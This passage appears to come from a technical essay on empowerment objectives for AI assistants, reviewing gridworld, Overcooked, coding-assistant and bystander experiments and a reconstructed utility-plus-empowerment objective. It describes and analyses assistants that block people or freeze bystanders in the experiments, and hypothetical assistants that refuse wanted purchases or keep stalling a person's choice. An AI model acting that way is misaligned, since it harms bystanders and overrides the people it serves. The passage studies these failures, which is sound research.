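In another test, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, so the leader needed no help. But a helper with a short horizon and a high discount factor stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because there were few places to go from inside the corridor. A helper with a long horizon and a high discount factor stayed out of the way. When the helper looks far enough ahead, it takes into account that the leader can walk back out, so entering the corridor removes few of the leader's options.

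Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' method on these grids, with horizons from 1 to 12 steps. The helper opened the door only at horizons of 2 to 5 and left the corridor clear only at 1 and 2. Only a horizon of 2 worked in both tests, and a designer who didn't know the leader's goals would have had no obvious reason to choose it. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the variance proxy mixed up the leader's options with the helper's.

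For larger games, they used immediate choice. In a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from three pursuers. The leader's next move is harder to predict when it has several escape routes than when it is cornered, so the helpers learned to keep the pursuers away. The pursuers caught the leader less often than when the helpers were trained on the leader's own reward.

This result is surprising because the leader's own reward directly measures what the helpers were supposed to achieve. Franzmeyer and colleagues attribute it to how often the helpers received useful feedback. The leader's reward changes mainly when the leader is caught, while immediate choice changes at every step. Immediate choice may therefore have been easier to learn from without being a better goal. It would also be high for a leader who couldn't decide where to go.

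A test without movement was more like using money. At each step, the helper divided one unit of each of three resources between two consumers, each of whom wanted only two of the three. When the helper did this at random, about 34 per cent of attempts to consume a resource failed. This fell to about 8 per cent when the helper was trained on the consumers' own rewards, and to between 7 and 8 per cent when it maximised their choice. The results varied too much to show which of the last two methods was better.

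In the last case, the helper had no access to the consumers' rewards, but it did have evidence about what they wanted, because Franzmeyer and colleagues measure choice based on how the leader actually behaves. Giving someone a resource they never use opens no new states to them if they behave as usual. Part of the measure's success may therefore come from preferences that it reflects indirectly.

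### Learning how much a person's actions matter

Random simulated futures become a poor guide to empowerment as tasks grow more complicated. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced them with an estimate of effective empowerment learned from experience. Their measure asks how much a person's current action $a$ changes the probability of a later state $s^+$:

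$$I(a;s^+\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a)}{P(s^+\mid s)}\right]$$

The later state can be many steps away, and the assistant adds up this measure over time with a discount.

To estimate the ratio in this formula, the system learns to tell whether a later state followed from a given situation or came from elsewhere in its records. One part of the model uses the person's action to do this, and another part does not. The difference between their scores estimates the logarithm of the ratio. The assistant receives this difference as a reward, so it learns to act in ways that give the person's actions more influence over later states.

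Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment $\mathcal{E}$ and the average reward $J$ that people obtain:

$$J\;\ge\;\frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

The theorem assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational with reliability $\beta$ and that $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. Their possible reward functions must be spread evenly over all the states, so that no state is a more likely goal than any other. Finally, every state must eventually be reachable. Myers and colleagues call this ergodicity, a term that usually means people can get from any state to any other, which would exclude one-way doors.

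Even under these conditions, the theorem gives only a minimum for the average reward. If $\beta=e$, this minimum is $\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$, so raising effective empowerment from 0.04 to 0.16 raises it from 0.2 to 0.4. But people might already have been getting 0.5 at the lower empowerment, and could get less at the higher one. The average is also taken over every possible goal, so the theorem guarantees nothing to a person with one particular goal.

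On Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks, the new estimate and the variance proxy eventually did about equally well, although the assistant using the new estimate learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, the variance proxy did worse than an assistant that moved at random, and the new estimate did much better than either.

Myers and colleagues then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together. The simulated person was a program trained to imitate a player. The table shows the average scores in three kitchens.

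| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Variance proxy | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, the assistant that inferred the person's reward did much worse than one that moved at random. Because it was a weak baseline, these scores don't show that protecting options is generally better than learning what people want.

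In one kitchen, the empowerment assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot. A different pot was nearly full, and filling it might have produced a meal sooner, but adding to the person's pot made their choice matter more.

### Leaving decisions to the programmer

These assistants all worked in games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, October 2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as someone types. Coding assistants often suggest a large block that contains a wrong assumption, which the programmer accepts and then has to fix. The paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

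The method finds these points by how predictable the text is. Given the program so far, $\ell_{1:n}$, and the text that someone actually wrote next, it selects the longest continuation that a language model $\hat\pi$ finds sufficiently likely:

$$i^*=\max\{\,i:\;-\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid\ell_{1:n})<\eta\,\}$$

The whole continuation must have a probability above $2^{-\eta}$, which is about 80 per cent when $\eta=0.32$. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 99, 98, 95 and 60 per cent, the first three together have a probability of 92 per cent and all four have 55 per cent, so the assistant learns to suggest only the first three.

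The method is related to empowerment because predictable actions can't carry much information about the future. The effective empowerment of the next piece of text is at most its entropy, so if the entropy is low, little depends on who writes it. However, the method doesn't measure how many options the programmer has afterwards. Entropy is also an imperfect guide to importance, since a variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference, and a common bug may be easy to predict but still matter.

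Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems, without any ratings from people. They tested the assistants on 554 other problems, using a larger language model in place of a human programmer. This model accepted or rejected each suggestion and then added a little code of its own. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with Empower and with the best of the other assistants, which included untrained models and models trained on continuations of a fixed or random length.

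| Assistant's model | Gemma as programmer: Empower | Gemma: best alternative | Llama as programmer: Empower | Llama: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 10.1 | 24.9 | 17.4 |

Empower did best in every case, though its lead for Qwen3-8B with the Llama programmer could be chance, since standard errors were as high as 2 percentage points. It was compared only with other assistants, not with the simulated programmer working alone, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from useful help and how much from doing less damage.

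Eighteen people then tried two assistants based on Llama-3.1-8B. One assistant used Empower, and the other was the untrained model with suggestions limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text). Each person worked on one problem for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each assistant, in random order.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| People who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
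| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. People rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from each assistant, so much of Empower's appeal may have been that it interrupted less. An assistant that simply made fewer and shorter suggestions might have done nearly as well, but the study did not include one.

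The threshold was also much looser than in the simulation. After a pilot study, Ellis and colleagues set $\eta=4$, which allows any continuation with a probability above about 6 per cent. The people in the study therefore preferred an assistant that went well beyond the obvious continuations. The right threshold may depend on the task and the user, so choosing it would again require some knowledge of what people want.

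The problems were short exercises with fixed tests. Ellis and colleagues note that real code often differs greatly in style and difficulty, and leave it for later work.

### Harm to other people

In all of these trials, the assistant had no reason to protect anyone except the people it was helping. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a bystander. In their first experiments, a simulated user and a bystander could both earn a reward by reaching the same square, and neither lost anything if the other got there too. An assistant that increased the user's options still used a box to block a hallway that the bystander needed. This happened with all four measures of options that Yang and colleagues tried, including the variance proxy and Franzmeyer and colleagues' discrete and entropic choice.

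The four hand-made grids could be special cases, so a later version of the paper used 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids. The assistant either maximised the user's empowerment or inferred the user's goal and helped them reach it. Yang and colleagues counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened.

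| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results when the assistant had to stand next to a box to move it. The differences in the last two rows are too large to be due to chance. An assistant can therefore harm bystanders under either objective, and in these grids the harm was often worse when it pursued the user's inferred goal.

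The assistants harmed the bystander in different ways. One that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the trial. This happened when it was maximising empowerment but not when it was inferring the user's goal. One that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap and stood in it. In another grid, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them did not help the user.

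Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander to stop them from interfering. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this because it calculated the user's options assuming the bystander would move at random. They also suggest that the empowerment assistant had more ways to help the user without hindering the bystander because it could move any box.

Their theorem gives a condition under which harm is certain. Call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta$. Let $m$ be how much more often the assistant makes such trade-offs than a reference assistant does, added up over time with a discount. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the bystander could gain from all the other differences between the two assistants. The bystander ends up with less empowerment if

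$$m\,\delta>\varepsilon$$

For example, if the assistant makes 5 extra trade-offs that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.4 bits, the bystander loses at least 2 bits. If the assistant's other behaviour restores at most 1.5 bits, the bystander is still at least 0.5 bits worse off. The condition shows that harm depends on what the assistant chooses to do, as well as on whether the environment allows trade-offs. But it does little more than add up gains and losses, so a designer would need to know how the assistant behaves before using the condition to predict harm.

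The rates also depend on the grids. The program that generated them put the user where boxes could trap them and made sure that the bystander could reach a goal, so the user needed help and the bystander could lose access to the goal. In a separate set of 110 grids, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. None of these figures is an estimate of how often an assistant would disempower a bystander in a home or a hospital.

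The obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. In those 106 grids, an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's in 52 per cent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight, whereas Heitzig and Potham's aggregate gives more protection to people with little power. Either way, someone who buys an assistant may get less help from it because it also helps other people.

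### What simulated people and short tasks leave out

Cannell's proposal is about goals that may be decades away. In these trials, the goal was a square on a grid, a landing site, a meal or a working program, and the researchers knew it all along, although the assistants did not know it in advance. The 38 people in the two human studies pursued assigned goals for minutes at a time. The trials therefore can't show whether more options help people whose goals are still forming.

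Simulated people also can't show most of the ways an assistant might change someone. The users in Yang and colleagues' grids always planned a route to their goal, so no assistant could have persuaded them to want something else, made them dependent on its help or worn down their confidence. An objective that rewards such behaviour can look harmless when the simulated person can't respond to it. The people who played Lunar Lander could respond, but their copilot could only control the thrusters, which gave it few ways to influence them.

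Finally, reaching a goal in these experiments rarely meant giving up anything the person might want later. Myers and colleagues warn about a family who decide to have a child and then have far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant shouldn't stand in their way, but one that maximised their options might. Researchers could test this with smaller commitments, such as a non-refundable train ticket. They could ask people privately what they planned to do, let them talk to an assistant that protects their options, and see how many still bought the ticket and were glad they had.

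## Joining a learned short-term utility to an empowerment term

An assistant that only protected people's options would have a reason to talk them out of buying a non-refundable train ticket, however much they wanted the trip. Cannell's answer to this kind of problem was to add a learned model of what people want in the near term. He described the combination in words and did not write it as a single formula, so the following is a reconstruction:

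$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\,\hat u(s_k,a_k)\;+\;\lambda\,\gamma^h\,\mathfrak{E}(s_h)\right]$$

Here $\hat u$ is the system's learned estimate of the person's immediate utility, $h$ is the cutoff, and $\mathfrak{E}(s_h)$ is the person's empowerment at the cutoff, in bits. The weight $\lambda$ converts bits into units of utility. The assistant chooses the plan with the highest $J$.

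This reconstruction is a charitable reading of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* because it counts a person's power only once, at the cutoff. The paper's formulas add up that power at every future step, which would give the assistant more reason to keep someone in a hall with one-way doors.

### Similar objectives

Researchers had already combined reward with empowerment, but for a different purpose. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, wanted programs to learn faster. They trained a program with behaviour $\pi$ to maximise

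$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\gamma^t\left[\alpha R(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\log\frac{p(a_t\mid s_{t+1},s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\right]$$

The logarithm is large when someone who saw the result could work out which action the program took. Its average is the mutual information between the action and the next state.

Leibfried and colleagues combined reward and empowerment on a small grid, with the goal in the lower left and the squares with the most options in the upper right. With all the weight on reward, the squares near the goal had the highest values. When all the weight was on empowerment, the open squares had the highest values, and corners and dead ends had the lowest. In simulated robot tasks, adding empowerment often helped early in training, when the program was still poor at earning rewards, but it did not consistently beat the best standard method. They explain that the two terms can conflict when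 the rewarding states offer few options, and suggest changing the weights during training.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, studied unwanted side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. They reasoned that the vase matters because someone may want the robot to do something with it later. Their program therefore receives the reward for its current task plus a bonus for being able to do other tasks afterwards:

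$$\lambda\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps that task would take from state $s$. With $\gamma=0.9$, a task that would take five steps contributes 0.59 times its probability, and an impossible task contributes nothing. The program receives the full bonus when the current task ends and a small fraction of it at each earlier step.

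In one test, a box blocked the way to the goal, and every route made it impossible to return to the starting state. A program rewarded for being able to return therefore had no reason to prefer one route over another, and it pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck. The program with the bonus for future tasks took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved.

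*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) replaces the count of options with a forecast of what others will want. A program earns its own reward while it works. When it finishes, it also receives the average utility that others can expect from then on, across several possibilities for what they value. Two "caring coefficients" set how much each part counts.

To apply this to the 100-dollar meal, suppose the person has a 25 per cent chance of needing the money for a repair worth 12 units to them, and the money is worth 1 unit otherwise. Keeping it is worth $0.25\times12+0.75\times1=3.75$ units, so an assistant with both coefficients set to 1 would buy a meal worth 5 units. But the assistant would need to know what the person might want later and how much, which is the knowledge Cannell hoped to do without.

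| Objective | What counts now | What counts later | Whose future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibfried and colleagues | Reward set by the designers | Empowerment | The program's |
| Krakovna and colleagues | Reward for the current task | Ability to do other tasks | The program's |
| Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues | The program's own reward | Expected utility | Other agents' |
| Du and colleagues | Reward set by the designers | Estimated empowerment | The person's |
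| Cannell's proposal, as reconstructed | Utility learned from the person | Empowerment | The person's |

There seems to be no published test of the objective in the last row. The closest is the Lunar Lander experiment by Du and colleagues, but their copilot learned from a landing reward that the researchers specified. They left combining empowerment with inferred goals for future work, but noticed that the two could help each other. When their goal-inferring assistant got stuck after putting a block on top of the person's goal, switching to empowerment would have made it move the block.

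Later work has mostly tried to do without the learned utility. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* treats empowerment as a proxy for the person's whole reward function. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* adopts the working hypothesis that a system can be both useful and safe without knowing people's actual goals, and leaves testing to a companion paper.

### What a bit is worth

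Suppose the system has learned that the meal would give the person 5 units of utility tonight. Buying it would lower their empowerment from 3 bits to 2, and keeping the money would give them nothing tonight. Ignoring discounting, the totals are:

| Choice | Utility tonight | Bits left | Total at $\lambda=4$ | Total at $\lambda=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the meal | 5 | 2 | 13 | 17 |
| Keep the money | 0 | 3 | 12 | 18 |

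The assistant buys the meal at $\lambda=4$ and refuses at $\lambda=6$. So $\lambda$ is the rate at which the person trades pleasure for options, and the assistant has to learn it from them. The assistant can learn utility from choices only up to an unknown scale, so a designer can't expect one value of $\lambda$, fixed in advance, to suit everyone.

Present bias distorts the most obvious evidence for $\lambda$, which is how people choose between enjoying something now and keeping their options for later. Suppose that, on reflection, someone would want at least 6 units of pleasure for each bit of empowerment they give up. In the restaurant, they give everything later half its usual weight, so they accept any meal worth more than 3 units. A system that learned from their purchases without correcting for this bias would infer $\lambda=3$ and buy the 5-unit meal. If it had learned from choices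 they made a week ahead, it would have inferred $\lambda=6$ and not bought the meal.

A $\lambda$ that is accurate for one decision might not be accurate for another. A drop from 3 bits to 2 leaves four of eight possible futures. The four that disappear might be minor purchases, or they might include paying the rent. The loss is one bit in both cases, but the person might give up 3 units to avoid the first and 50 to avoid the second. If a meal worth 5 units were at stake in each case, an assistant with a single $\lambda$ would get at least one of the decisions wrong.

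The logarithm does help in one respect. If the meal closes off four futures for someone who has 1,000, they lose only about 0.006 bits, so even at $\lambda=6$ the assistant would buy them almost any meal they liked. It would sensibly be more careful with the money of someone who started with only eight futures.

In the experiments, researchers could set the weight by checking whether the program succeeded. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and chose 0.001 because it led to the most landings. Krakovna and colleagues used the highest weight that still let the program complete its current task. If the person had asked for the meal, this rule would set $\lambda$ just below 5. The assistant would always carry out the request and use the empowerment term only to choose how, for example by finding the same meal for 60 dollars. This is a good way to avoid needless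 waste, but it assumes that the request is worth carrying out.

### Errors the empowerment term doesn't correct

Suppose the person's rate of exchange is 4, but the 5 units reflect an impulse and the meal will give them only 2. Buying the meal is then worth $2+4\times2=10$ and keeping the money is worth 12, but the assistant buys the meal because it calculates 13 for buying. Raising $\lambda$ to 6 would prevent this mistake, but the assistant would then refuse meals that really were worth 5 units.

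The opposite error can occur when people's feedback already takes the future into account. Someone might then rate the meal at $5-4=1$, and the assistant would subtract the lost bit a second time. It would value buying at $1+8=9$, so it would refuse a meal the person should have.

Other harms do not affect empowerment. Suppose an assistant recommends a dull series and the person spends the evening watching it. The next morning they have the same money, health and friends, and so the same 3 bits of empowerment. The empowerment term scores the wasted evening the same as a wonderful one, so only $\hat u$ can distinguish them. If the assistant learned $\hat u$ from viewing time, it might recommend a similar series every night. The person could waste hundreds of evenings a year this way with no loss of empowerment.

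Empowerment can also stay the same when someone's options change. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a measure of how many states someone can reliably reach does not change when one reachable state replaces another. An assistant could sell someone's violin and buy a bicycle, leaving them with as many possible futures as before but no way to play. Comparing the two situations one goal at a time would reveal the loss. But it would also count against a swap the person had wanted, unless the system knew they no longer cared about the violin.

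### Where to put the cutoff

A short cutoff makes the assistant myopic. Suppose a dental filling lowers someone's utility by 3 units today and spares them 10 units of toothache next month, but makes no lasting difference to their options. An assistant with a one-week cutoff would cancel the appointment, because neither term includes the toothache. It would also have a reason to postpone unpleasant things until after the cutoff. If the cutoff were midnight on Sunday, the assistant would count a second bottle of wine that evening in full, but might not count a hangover that ended by Monday afternoon.

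A cutoff two months away would include the toothache, but the assistant would then need to predict two months of the person's feelings. To cover most of what matters to a patient person, the cutoff would have to be much later. If every year is equally good and the discount rate is 5 per cent, the first 14 years carry only half the total weight. The learned model would then have to predict how the person will feel about jobs, homes and relationships they don't have yet, which is the problem the empowerment term was supposed to solve.

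At a discount rate of 50 per cent, half the weight falls in the first 1.7 years, which is more manageable. But the mathematical arguments for using empowerment, including the theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, apply only to patient people, for whom the empowerment term has to account for almost all the weight and any error in $\lambda$ matters most.

If the cutoff always stays the same number of steps ahead, the assistant can also keep postponing something it knows the person wants. In the hall with one-way doors, the person has 2.3 bits of empowerment. In room 3 they would have none, but would get 1 unit of utility at each step after entering. Suppose the assistant knows this, $\lambda=4$ and the cutoff is always 10 steps away. Entering the room gives 9 units before the cutoff, while staying preserves empowerment worth 9.3 units, so the assistant advises the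 person to wait. The calculation is the same at every later step, so the assistant keeps giving that advice. With a cutoff 11 steps away, entering gives 10 units and the assistant lets them enter at once.

A designer could instead tie the cutoff to an event, such as the end of dinner. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that if an objective counts the future only when a task ends, a program may avoid ending the task when the future looks bad. They prove that the program will eventually finish if finishing is possible, every step is penalised and there is no discounting. An errand could meet those conditions, but a pleasant dinner has no penalty at each step, so an assistant might have a reason to prolong it.

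### Letting people spend what they have

Steiner and Byrnes objected that an AI system that maximised people's power would never want them to use that power. The combined objective partly addresses this objection, since the assistant buys the meal at $\lambda=4$. But the assistant still counts every use of an option as a loss, and it will oppose any spending whose benefit $\hat u$ omits or underestimates.

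Krakovna and colleagues built a small example of this problem. A program moves through a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, who will eat it. Eating the sushi makes any future task that involves it impossible. The program made a detour to take the dish off the belt when it had the bonus for future tasks, but went straight to its goal without the bonus.

They fixed this by comparing the program's situation with what would have happened if it had done nothing. The program gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the task would have been possible anyway. Since the customer would have eaten the sushi, the program gains nothing by saving it. With this change, the exact version never interfered, and a version that estimated the bonus with a neural network interfered in about 5 per cent of runs, down from 64 per cent. Both versions avoided side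 effects as well as before.

An assistant with the same rule would have no reason to stop someone from buying a meal themselves. It might still be reluctant to order the meal for them, because the money would have stayed in their account if the assistant had done nothing. It would also lose a good reason to help someone who has forgotten that their passport is about to expire. Their options will shrink by default, so the assistant would get no credit for reminding them. Krakovna and colleagues also leave open how to define doing nothing, which is harder for an assistant that already manages someone's calendar and bank account than for a program on a grid.

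One of Cannell's own replies to the objection in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* is instead to discount future empowerment at the same rate as people discount the future, so that the system will accept fewer options later in exchange for more options soon. This would help someone who wants to use their savings to move to a livelier city now, but not someone who wants to eat an expensive meal alone at home. The meal provides pleasure but no new options, soon or later, so a system that valued only options would not buy it at any discount rate.

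He also replies that most spending converts one kind of power into another. Suppose $\lambda=6$ and a dinner reduces empowerment by one bit, as before. Dinner with an old friend gives 5 units of pleasure and restores 0.2 bits by keeping up the friendship, for a net gain of $5-6\times0.8=0.2$. The assistant would approve this dinner but refuse the same meal eaten alone. This reply weakens the objection, since people share many of the things they spend money on.

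But it also makes the assistant treat friends as a source of options. Dinner with an influential acquaintance might give only 2 units of pleasure but restore 0.9 bits, for a net gain of $2-6\times0.1=1.4$, so the assistant would recommend the acquaintance. The old friend may give the person years of pleasure after the cutoff, but the objective counts this only if it increases the person's options. All of these figures are invented, and an assistant would need some way to estimate how many bits a friendship is worth.

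Finally, Cannell expects that people with far more knowledge and time to think would look much further ahead, and that people in an advanced future could enjoy almost any pleasure for free. If pleasures were free, having a meal would not reduce people's empowerment, and that conflict would disappear. But decisions about how to spend time or whom to live with would still close off options, even for very rich people. And more patient people should still use their options eventually, even if they should wait longer to do so.

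This reply is also a prediction about people's future selves. If an assistant applied the $\lambda$ of a wiser future self to someone today, it would refuse them meals they wanted because of a judgement they had never made.

The combined objective handles spending well without any of these replies in one case, when the person is near death. Cannell notes that a person's empowerment falls to almost nothing as death approaches. If someone will die before the cutoff, the empowerment term is zero whatever they do, so the assistant would help them spend their savings on a last holiday. If they wanted to leave the money to their children, the assistant would have to learn that wish as part of $\hat u$, since the empowerment term covers only the person's own options.

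### Asking people on reflection

A simpler way to catch an impulse is to ask people about it later. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users periodically, as people do in close relationships, and that developers could train on long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction. They also suggest models that remember a user's values. They did not test these ideas.

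For the meal, the assistant could ask a few days later whether it had been worth the money. If the person is glad they bought a meal that gave them 5 units of pleasure but regrets one that gave them 3 and reduced their options by the same amount, their $\lambda$ is between 3 and 5. The assistant could use these answers to set the weight in the combined objective. It could also ask in advance, for example by letting the person set a monthly budget for eating out. Within the budget, it would need to know only which meals they enjoy.

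Reflection and the empowerment term catch different problems:

| Problem | Empowerment term | Asking people later |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse purchase | Prevents it only if $\lambda$ is high enough | Usually reveals it |
| Wasted evening | Misses it | Reveals it if the person considers the lost time |
| Passport that expires unnoticed | Can detect it | Misses it until the person wants to travel |
| False belief that the person still holds | Misses it if the measure ignores beliefs | Misses it |

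Asking people is probably the better remedy for everyday decisions, because it deals directly with overrated pleasures and wasted time. It is less useful for options that people don't know they have lost. For those, an empowerment term might work best as a warning, with the assistant pointing out, for example, that a passport is about to expire and leaving the decision to the person.

The two methods could also share information. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to learn which future tasks are likely, instead of treating them all as equally likely. An assistant that asked people which options they cared about could give more weight to the rent money than to four minor purchases, and tell whether someone still wanted the violin. To do this, it would need to learn their long-term goals, but only roughly.

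People reflecting on an evening may misremember how it felt, and an assistant that talks to them every day can influence what they conclude. Reflection works best for decisions people make often. Someone can compare dozens of dinners and adjust their budget, but they may buy a house or decide to have a child only once, and their answers about dinners are weak evidence of how many options they would give up for either.
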